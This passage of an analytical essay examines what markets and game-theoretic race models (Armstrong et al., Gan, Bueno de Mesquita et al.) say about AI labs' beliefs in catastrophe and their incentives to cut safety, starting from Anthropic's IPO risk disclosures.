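The risk warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of what a company believes. Investors who lose money can sue over a serious risk that the company failed to mention, so its lawyers have good reason to mention everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A company commits itself to very little when it warns of a risk without giving a probability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is far more informative than saying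 that it "could".

Most reporters found the warnings extraordinarily frank, but thezvi, who has followed the company's statements for years, thought they were too mild. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most problems of controlling AI as routine, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. I think both reactions are reasonable, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but restrained for a company whose chief executive gives odds like those.

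The founders' wealth is just as hard to interpret. The seven held about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe might keep such a stake because shares and cash would be equally useless afterwards. They might also keep it because they think Anthropic makes the catastrophe less likely, which is how the founders present the company in their letter to shareholders.

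Anthropic's amended prospectus uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI. Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* (2026) traces the change to a presidential order of 29 September, which told federal agencies to adopt the term. The wording is therefore not evidence of whether Anthropic expects a singularity. The business plan is better evidence. In thezvi's reading, the core of that plan is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without it.

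### Why the share price cannot settle the matter

Under conditional valuation, very different beliefs about extinction can lead to the same price. Suppose a share will be worth $200 if Anthropic succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the alternative is holding cash. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Success | Business failure | Extinction | Most the investor would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
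| Optimist | 50% | 50% | 0% | 200 × 0.50 ÷ 1.00 = $100 |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 80% | 200 × 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = $100 |
| Sceptic | 25% | 75% | 0% | 200 × 0.25 ÷ 1.00 = $50 |

The optimist and the pessimist would pay the same price, even though the pessimist thinks humanity will probably die out. Only the sceptic, who doubts the business, would pay less. A price near $100 suggests that buyers think success is fairly likely compared with ordinary failure, but it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. News about extinction would lower the price only if it made Anthropic's success less likely relative to ordinary failure.

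Anthropic's debt has the same limitation. thezvi compares the company's shares with its riskier debt, which he says was trading at a yield of about 8.5%, and writes that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". Lenders want to be paid for the risk that Anthropic goes bankrupt while courts and banks still exist, but they can't collect anything extra if nobody survives.

The listing also offers no comparison between prices before and after the warnings, because Anthropic published them more than three weeks before the shares began trading publicly. Strong demand shows that the warnings did not put off enough buyers to spoil the sale. Some buyers may have thought the danger was nonsense, others may have believed it was real but left it out of their valuation, and an index fund would have bought the shares anyway.

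### OpenAI's notice

OpenAI once told investors almost exactly what Miller had imagined. In the operating agreement of its for-profit arm, OpenAI Global, LLC, it prominently warned investors that they could lose all their money. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI also warned that its mission took precedence over profit and that it might never make a profit.

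Investors still put in billions of dollars. This fits Miller's prediction, but a more mundane explanation fits equally well: investors may have treated the notice as eccentric legal text and looked at the sales figures.

The notice belonged to a structure that OpenAI replaced in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Investors now own ordinary shares, and the old limits on their returns no longer apply. The notice is therefore best read as a record of what OpenAI told its earlier backers. OpenAI has not published everything it tells investors in private funding rounds, so it may still use similar language there. Khaleej Times says OpenAI is reportedly considering a stock market listing in 2027, which would require it to publish its own list of risks.

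### What interest rates can add

Share prices reveal little about how likely investors think extinction is, but interest rates may reveal more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish based a test on the idea that people who expect either extinction or sudden riches save less, which pushes rates up.

Their test uses the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation. In a simplified version of the standard economic model:

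real interest rate ≈ impatience + (a × expected growth) + yearly chance of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer having things now to having them later. The number a measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, a is 1 and the economy grows by 2% a year, the real rate is about 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, the real rate would be about 31%. With 2% growth and a 10% chance of extinction each year, it would be about 13%.

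The researchers checked the claim about growth against data from many countries, using surveys to estimate expected inflation. Higher expected growth was associated with higher long-term real interest rates. The claim about extinction has to rest mostly on theory.

In early 2023, a thirty-year inflation-protected US government bond paid roughly 1.5% a year. The original argument was that a yield this low meant markets did not expect either explosive growth or extinction in the next few decades. By the middle of 2025 the yield had risen to about 2.5%, but large government deficits could explain that rise. For late 2026, the 8.5% yield on Anthropic's debt gives a rough upper limit on the real interest rate. Because that yield also covers inflation and the risk of bankruptcy, lenders were demanding far less than the returns that would go with growth of 30% a year.

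The test is much better at detecting a confident belief in an imminent singularity than a moderate worry about a distant one. Amodei puts the risk at 10% to 25% but gives no date. If that risk were spread evenly over thirty years, it would add only about 0.4 to 1 percentage point to the yearly interest rate, which is easy to miss among the other things that move bond markets. If the same risk fell within five years, it would add about 2 to 6 points to the rate on a five-year bond. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that most investors don't share the most alarming short-term forecasts, but weak evidence about whether they share the less alarming or longer-term ones.

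Low rates also don't prove that the alarming forecasts are wrong. In most markets, investors who know better than the crowd can profit by betting against it, and their bets correct the price. An investor who expects explosive growth can bet that interest rates will rise and spend the winnings later, but one who expects extinction profits only if other people become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. Otherwise they can only save less, and a few thousand people saving less will not move the world's interest rates.

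### How bonds reacted to new models

The level of interest rates depends on many things at once. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, instead examines how US bond yields changed around each of the major AI model releases of 2023 and 2024. If a release convinced investors that either a boom or a catastrophe was more likely, long-term yields should have risen.

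Bond yields fell, with both the average and the median response negative, and stayed lower for weeks. The drop was concentrated in bonds with many years to maturity, and it appeared in ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds. Because yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi interpret the result with a model in which one typical household does all the saving. In that model, yields fall if the household expects its consumption to grow more slowly, or if it thinks extinction or an economy with no scarcity has become less likely. These two outcomes have the same effect on yields because an extra dollar is useless in both, and they are very close to what Miller calls foom. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, since it leads people to save more, but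 Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that it drove the result.

A small change in bond yields can reflect a substantial change in investors' beliefs. If the yield on a ten-year bond fell by a tenth of a percentage point solely because investors thought foom less likely, their estimate of the chance of foom within those ten years would have fallen by about one percentage point.

The study measures how the releases changed investors' expectations. It cannot establish what those expectations were to begin with, so it does not show that investors consider foom unlikely. Because prices respond to surprises, yields would fall if investors had feared or hoped that a new model would be a giant leap and it turned out to be merely very good, even if it was the best model ever built.

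Yields might also fall because investors take AI more seriously. The model assumes a single household that receives all the gains from growth, but real households share them unequally. In Chen's model of a singularity, the economy gets richer while the typical household gets poorer. People who expect to get poorer have a reason to save more, which would push yields down. The fall in yields after a release would then reflect fear for jobs, and the interest-rate test of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish could miss a singularity that most people expected to make them worse off.

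Coincidence is harder to rule out than either of these readings. There were only a limited number of major releases in 2023 and 2024, and bond yields moved a great deal in those years as investors revised their guesses about inflation and the US central bank. Other news always arrives in the weeks after a release. Repeating the study on the releases of 2025 and 2026 would be more useful than further argument over the first sample, particularly since the later models do a measurable share of AI research.

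## Why would a firm that would itself suffer from a disaster still cut safety?

Miller's small investors can leave extinction out of their valuations because they don't expect their own money to make it more likely. The people who run a frontier lab can't reason this way, because how carefully they work might decide whether they and their families survive. That gives them a reason to take every useful precaution, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition could stop them. The paper first appeared as a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, then in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, and many later models of AI races build on it.

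### The model

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how fast it could work without precautions and is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 therefore has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

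μ determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that abandons all its precautions adds only 1 point to a score that might otherwise reach 9. If μ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by taking no precautions while the other takes them all.

Each team receives:

- 1 if its own project succeeds
- 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds
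- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it

Enmity, e, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, including the one that caused it. Surprisingly, the teams still cut safety, even though the model includes no one else. They are unlike the company in the bakery comparison, which gambled with losses that fell mostly on other people. Adding bystanders whose losses the teams ignored would not change what the teams do, but it would make the outcome much worse for the world.

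The teams still have a reason to take some precautions. *Superintelligence 28*, notes for a reading group on one of Bostrom's books, points out that a team that spent nothing on safety would win a world worth nothing, so a team would often prefer a smaller chance of winning something valuable.

### How much safety each team chooses

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the truth, because organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

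Since the n teams are identical, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- The gain: its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, se. The total gain is ε × se/μ.
- The cost: if the team wins, its project is now more likely to end in disaster by ε. It wins one race in n, so the cost is ε × 1/n.

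If the gain exceeds the cost, every team cuts a little more. They stop when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

This is the Nash equilibrium, where a team's gain from a small cut in safety equals its expected loss. Having more teams is dangerous because the gain stays the same while the expected loss shrinks. A team's own recklessness matters only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more teams.

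In the second case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not anyone else's. The same reasoning gives

s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Weak teams therefore take fewer precautions than strong ones.

In the third case, all capabilities are public, and the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's advantage over the runner-up. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must choose a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as the first is no larger than the second, so the leader can afford

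s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. Their formulas give these results when μ is 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities public |
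|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

The percentages show how the risk responds when something in the model changes. They aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of μ or e.

The race also leaves the teams worse off by their own standards. If two teams with an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities both took full precautions, each would have a 50% chance of a successful project. In the equilibrium, each still wins half the time but succeeds in only three-quarters of its wins, so its chance falls to 37.5%. With five teams, each team's chance falls from 20% to 6%. All the teams would do better if they all took full precautions, but none can improve its own chance by taking more precautions alone.

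### Why knowledge makes the race more dangerous

A team that doesn't know its own capability has to choose a single safety level to cover every capability it might have. This makes it cautious, because in many of those cases it would win anyway and cutting safety would only put its prize at risk.

A team that knows it is weak has less reason to be cautious. It will rarely win, so it loses little by cutting safety and gains some chance of winning. Strong teams also have a reason to cut safety. They use part of their advantage to be safer, which brings the teams' scores closer together, and when scores are close, a small cut in safety lets a team overtake more rivals. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, therefore chooses 0.75, the same level every team chose when they knew nothing,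 and all weaker teams choose less.

When capabilities are public, a leader can take full precautions if it is far ahead but takes almost none if it is barely ahead. The average gap between the top two teams falls from 0.5 with two teams to 0.25 with five, so the leader in a crowded race can seldom be careful without risking its lead.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, total ignorance of capabilities is always the safest case, and most of the added risk comes from teams learning about their own capabilities. Making everything public after that adds at most two percentage points in the table, and at an enmity of 0.5 it reduces the risk, as the paper acknowledges. Their summary, that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, is therefore too simple. By contrast, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and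 Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

There is also an exception to the rule that extra teams increase the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If μ is large enough, this outweighs the extra competition. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. But μ is only that large if cutting corners gains a team very little. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a more recent model in which each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter.

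### What enmity means for a company

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the model to firms. An enmity of 0.4 means that a firm regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Two companies can be on polite terms and still have an enmity of 1, which means that each regards the other's victory as just as bad as a disaster.

Lost profit is one source of enmity. If the winner takes the whole market and the loser goes bankrupt, a company that cares only about its profits has an enmity of 1, because it ends up with nothing whether a rival wins or a disaster happens. This is easiest to imagine if the disaster falls short of extinction, as in Bova and colleagues' example of an accident that leads governments to ban the technology completely.

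For most of the firm's employees, though, losing the race would mean finding another job. Extinction would be enormously worse, so their personal enmity should be close to 0. How dangerous the race is depends partly on whether a lab's decisions follow the company's interests or its employees' interests.

Distrust can also produce enmity. A founder who would happily give up a fortune may believe that a rival would use a powerful AI to seize power or would hand it to a dictator. The founder might then see the rival's success as nearly as bad as a disaster. Even a lab that wants to save the world can therefore cut safety to keep a rival from winning.

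OpenAI and Anthropic both have large revenues, so coming second has not yet meant ruin. This is weak evidence that lost profit alone does not raise enmity to 1. Coming second might mean ruin if one of them built an AGI.

The risk of disaster falls as enmity does. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk for two teams that know nothing about either's capability, and reduces it from 75% to 54% for five teams whose capabilities are public. But when two teams each know only their own capability, an enmity of 0.1 still leaves an 18% risk. The weakest possible team almost never wins, so it has almost nothing to lose by abandoning precautions. A slightly stronger team might lose to it by staying careful, so it cuts safety as well, and the team above it does the same. Two labs that barely mind losing to each other could still race if each feared that the other would be less careful.

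Bova and colleagues use the model to study a proposal called the Windfall Clause, under which firms promise to give much of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. If every firm pledged half and valued those causes as highly as its own profits, enmity would halve. Five firms with an enmity of 1 would move from the second row of the table to the last. If the firms didn't value the causes at all, the pledge would change nothing. For the pledge to work, firms must also believe that a winner with immense power would keep its promise.

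Fear of the disaster also lowers enmity, e, which measures how bad losing to a rival is compared with a disaster. An article in Time magazine argues that AI differs from a classic arms race because the winner may be the AI itself, which can make rushing the losing move. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a similar idea by letting the disaster be much worse than losing, and presents this as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. The two models differ less than this suggests, because a low enmity also means that disaster is much worse than losing. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −9, then losing is 1 point worse than winning and a disaster is 10 points worse, which gives an enmity of 0.1.

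Their players are two countries that either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of disaster if they win. Suppose that they are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what it takes to succeed. With the cost of disaster measured in multiples of the value of winning, their equations give:

- below about 1.6, both countries race
- between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't
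- above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does

Fear of disaster can thus end a race, but without trust it has to be very strong. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Companies may also find it harder than countries do to accept a rival's victory, since a company can go bankrupt.

### Where real races differ

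In the model, the teams choose their safety levels once, whereas real labs release AI models every few months and can react to each other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study countries that decide once and countries that decide repeatedly. They find that cooperation becomes more stable when the expected losses from rushing exceed the advantage of being first, although the countries may still race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise find that both racing and slowing down can be stable at intermediate levels of danger.

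Repetition can also spread carelessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a two-player race of at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more right away, but it raised the player's risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

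The researchers had expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, though the evidence was weaker.

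This looks very much like the gradual cutting that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind. However, the experimenters looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. The setbacks also hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when one player's recklessness could ruin both.

The incentive to cut safety also depends on whether the race has a single winner. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but can also lead firms to wait too long to release a product because each wants to learn from its rivals' experiments. This reason to let a rival go first applies only to firms that expect accidents to be survivable, since nobody learns from one that kills everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic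 Risk* (2025) examines a winner-takes-all race in which a firm that waits suffers just as much from a rival's catastrophe as from its own, so the risk of catastrophe does not affect its choice between waiting and going ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. But several labs now run powerful models at the same time, and the slower ones don't close when a rival gets ahead. Suppose instead that every team finishes its project and that each project can fail independently. If enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the teams choose the same safety levels as before, because a losing team gets nothing whether or not there is a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster, however, rises from 25% to 44% with two teams, and from 70% to over 99% with five. At an enmity of 0.5, the same change lowers the risk. A losing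 team is now worse off if its own project causes a disaster, so five teams that would have accepted a 40% risk choose full safety.

Safety does not always slow a lab down. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that safety and capability were independent. AI that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful, and customers might prefer careful companies. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that write out their reasoning, which perform better and are easier for people to oversee. A lab has good reason to adopt precautions that improve its products, whether or not it has rivals. The race model still applies to the remaining precautions, such as another month of testing after an AI system is ready to sell. The race model assumes that every increase in safety reduces speed, but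 how many precautions actually do so is an empirical question.

The most worrying assumption is that every team knows how dangerous its own project is, because experts disagree enormously about this and a race favours those who worry least. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that people who are willing to abandon safety may win the race. Suppose that one of two teams takes no precautions because it wrongly believes that AI is harmless. Enmity is 1, μ is 1.5 and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. If the other team realises what is happening, its best response is to reduce its own safety from 0.75 to 0.5. It still loses 78% of the time, and the overall risk of disaster rises from 25% to 89%. The more teams there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake.

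## How much of the speed comes from competition, and would one careful firm help?

Economists were studying races between laboratories long before people worried about races between AI firms. Suppose two drug companies are competing for a patent worth $100 million, and each has an even chance of getting it. One company could raise its chance to 75% by spending another $20 million. The extra 25 percentage points are worth $25 million, so it spends the money. Its rival then does the same for the same reason, which brings both back to an even chance. Together they have spent another $40 million, and the only result is that the invention comes earlier.

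In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) and later models of patent races, a company's spending determines its rate of discovery, and its chance of winning depends on how that rate compares with its competitors' rates. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that competition in research can push innovation beyond the level that is best for society. It also found that competing firms may take too little risk, but this refers to the risk that a research project fails, which falls mostly on the firm that pays for it.

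The result depends on how much the loser gets. If the runner-up could copy the drug and earn $60 million, winning would be worth only $40 million more than losing. Raising the chance of winning by 25 percentage points would then be worth $10 million, so neither company would pay $20 million to do it. Patients benefit from getting the drug sooner, so a race that wastes the companies' money can still be good for the public. A race to build AI is harder to defend on those grounds if building it sooner also makes a catastrophe more likely.

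### A model of the last stretch

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts numbers on such a race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper from November 2026. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can do all machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab has a supply of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and divides it between serving customers, capability research and safety research. A lab at full speed uses 45% of its compute for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Gan fixes the safety share, so each lab's only decision is how much compute to move from customers to capability research. It makes that decision once, for the whole period.

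Compute doubles every six months, and better models also make research more productive, so progress speeds up. At full speed the period takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress happens in the last three. A lab that cuts its research share arrives later, but by less than one might expect, because it reaches each stage with more compute. With Gan's inputs, the number of months T that a lab needs at a research share of x% satisfies

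2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)

Halving the share from 50% to 25% therefore delays arrival from 18 months to 22.

The model measures danger by the hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per month, given that it has not yet occurred:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of each step up × pace) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A model might escape control at any time while it is in use, and stronger models are more dangerous. Training a stronger model carries a separate danger, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. At the normal rate of safety research, one year of learning cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

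Slowing down therefore has two opposite effects. Labs reach each stage knowing more about safety, but they also spend longer there. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add to the danger, and even labs that could coordinate perfectly would choose to hurry. With Gan's inputs, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra time. At full speed, the hazard over 18 months adds up to 1.39, a 75% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.39)). If all three labs arrived a month later, the total would fall by 0.083, lowering the chance to about 73%.

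### Why each lab hurries

A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, so every lab has a reason to slow down. But if only one lab delays by a month, the total hazard falls by a third as much as if all three did, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to about 74.3%. The other two labs benefit as much as the lab that waited, but that lab ignores their benefit when it decides whether to wait. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

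The lab that waits also pays the whole cost of waiting. It receives its future profits a month later, which reduces their value by 0.25%. It becomes less likely to win the prize (the extra profit that goes to the market leader), which costs it another 2.5%.

A racing lab will accept another month only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the total hazard by at least 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%), or about 8.3%. (Here a cut of 1% means subtracting 0.01 from the total.) Under a common rule that binds every lab at once, no lab falls behind its rivals by waiting, and the benefit to every lab is counted. The labs therefore accept any month that cuts the hazard by at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower.

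| | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the harm its own speed does | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No advantage from arriving first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

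The 37 months come from the formula above, and the other figures are Gan's. A limit on how long labs can wait makes a large difference. If the common rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the lowest chance of catastrophe it can achieve is 47%.

More safety research helps much less if the labs keep racing. If each lab had to give 25% of its compute to safety, the risk under a common rule would fall to 4.1%. Racing labs would respond to the lower danger by raising their capability research to 75%, the most the requirement would allow, and would still face a 54% risk.

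### How much of this is the contest?

Removing the advantage of arriving first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first starts to count all the harm its own speed does, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the advantage afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the advantage closes 65% of the gap.

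Neither order is the right one, because the two effects multiply. The labs' threshold is three times the sum of two costs, so ignoring the other labs' losses triples the effect of the contest. The result therefore can't be divided into one share due to the contest and another due to ignoring those losses.

A lab with no rivals would behave exactly as it would under the common rule, since it would have nobody to beat and nobody else's losses to ignore. In the everyday sense of the word, then, competition explains the whole gap in this model. The 91% and the 39% are answers to a narrower question about the wish to be first. (Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if each published every discovery immediately, because none could then get ahead.)

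The common rule maximizes the labs' combined payoff. That payoff leaves out both the people who would die in a catastrophe and the people who would benefit from getting better AI four years sooner, so the rule may not be the best policy for society.

### What the numbers rest on

Gan says the figures are a scenario and do not estimate any real lab's abilities or risk. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. The judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40% comes from the same example, and Gan uses it to calculate how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for the result.

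The strength of the contest is even less well supported. Gan assumes that racing labs give half their compute to capability research, and sets the value of a head start so that this is their best choice. At that speed, a month's delay would cut the hazard by 8.3%. Impatience and the hazard externality together explain why a lab would refuse a month's delay that cut the hazard by up to 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5 percentage points. Gan acknowledges that the contest's large share is partly a result of these assumptions.

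If labs really race that hard while knowing how great the danger is, there must be some reward for getting there first. But a simpler explanation for racing is that they don't believe the danger is anywhere near 75%. Gan's calculations for a 25% risk partly test this explanation. At that risk, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, for an average of 44%.

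The fitted value for how much a head start matters is not absurd. It implies that a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. But nobody has measured this value, and the results are very sensitive to it. If a head start mattered half as much, labs would use 8% of their compute for research and the risk would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would use 95%, the maximum, and the risk would be 81%.

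For some inputs, no value of a head start makes 50% the labs' best choice. The fit fails when:

- the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months
- the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%
- a strict safety regime would leave the risk above about 49%, instead of 40%
- more than about 79% of the danger comes from running models and less than 21% from training stronger ones (Gan assumes an even split)

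These cases are plausible. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the length of this period run from 9 to 18 months. Surveys of AI researchers put the median chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%, although Gan points out that the model's figure should be higher than most estimates because it assumes a full-speed takeoff.

Labs can still race when the fit fails. With a short takeoff, each month at a given stage is more dangerous, so labs have more reason to hurry through it. If Gan keeps the original value of a head start and shortens the takeoff to a year or less, the labs race at the maximum. At a risk below 11.8%, impatience and the hazard externality push labs past 50% even without a prize. If catastrophe is unlikely, the contest therefore explains less of the speed, and removing it would help less.

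The 69-month figure is especially doubtful because it requires compute to keep doubling every six months for almost six years, a nearly 2,900-fold increase. By the end, 0.06% of a lab's compute would be more than everything it had at the start. Real labs pay for new data centres with money from customers and investors who expect better AI models, and it is hard to see who would fund this expansion if those models improved so slowly. The model also leaves sales out of the labs' payoffs. This could bias the result in either direction, since a lab that cut its research would have more compute to sell, but its AI models would fall behind.

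### Adding labs

A smaller industry goes more slowly in the model:

| Racing labs | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each new lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from. It also reduces every other lab's share of the total danger, so each has less influence over whether the industry survives. Gan assumes here that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs don't always speed up when another joins, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

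*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but assumes that adding firms divides a fixed pool of resources, whereas in Gan's model every new lab brings its own compute. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

Their model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, AGI is worth building from a firm's point of view, even allowing for the danger. Above it, AGI is no longer worth building, but the firms race to build it anyway. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that AGI is worth 5 to the firm that builds it if it goes well, that it has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe costs every firm 10.

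- building AGI: 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1
- letting a rival build it: 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 10 = −4

A firm with no rivals would not build AGI, but would rather build it itself if it were sure that somebody else otherwise would. This is the same situation as Miller's mine, except that the diggers are in the position of his investors. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, this incentive may explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in the race.

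Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that number it makes AGI riskier. A government that restricted compute to reduce danger could therefore increase the danger if the industry had few firms.

### One lab slows down

If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06% and the other two choose their own levels, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule would lower it to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar share. A lab that cuts its research to 10% lowers the risk to 68%, while the same limit on all three would lower it to 52%.

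Gan correctly concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points would be an extraordinary achievement for a single company. Most of that reduction comes from the careful lab no longer adding to the danger itself. Even if the other two labs had not reacted, the risk would have fallen to about 61%.

The other two labs respond by cutting their research from 50% to 35%. Each now expects to win the prize about half the time instead of a third, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. The careful lab's own chance of winning falls from 33% to about 1%.

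Economists disagree about how rivals would respond if one firm became more cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if the firm can convincingly commit to more caution, which would make the race safer and could benefit every firm. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. The model's baseline is exactly at the boundary between the two, so rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people tended to copy their opponent's last choice, which gives some hope that caution could spread, although each player had only one rival to watch.

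All these models also leave out people moving between firms. If a lab slows down and its best researchers, customers and investors move to its rivals, those rivals will create part of the danger the lab avoided.

### The case for staying at the frontier

Many people inside the industry think a careful firm does more good by keeping up with its rivals. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the best-known statement of this view. Any lab that considers itself more responsible than the others can use the same argument, and most founders see their own lab that way.

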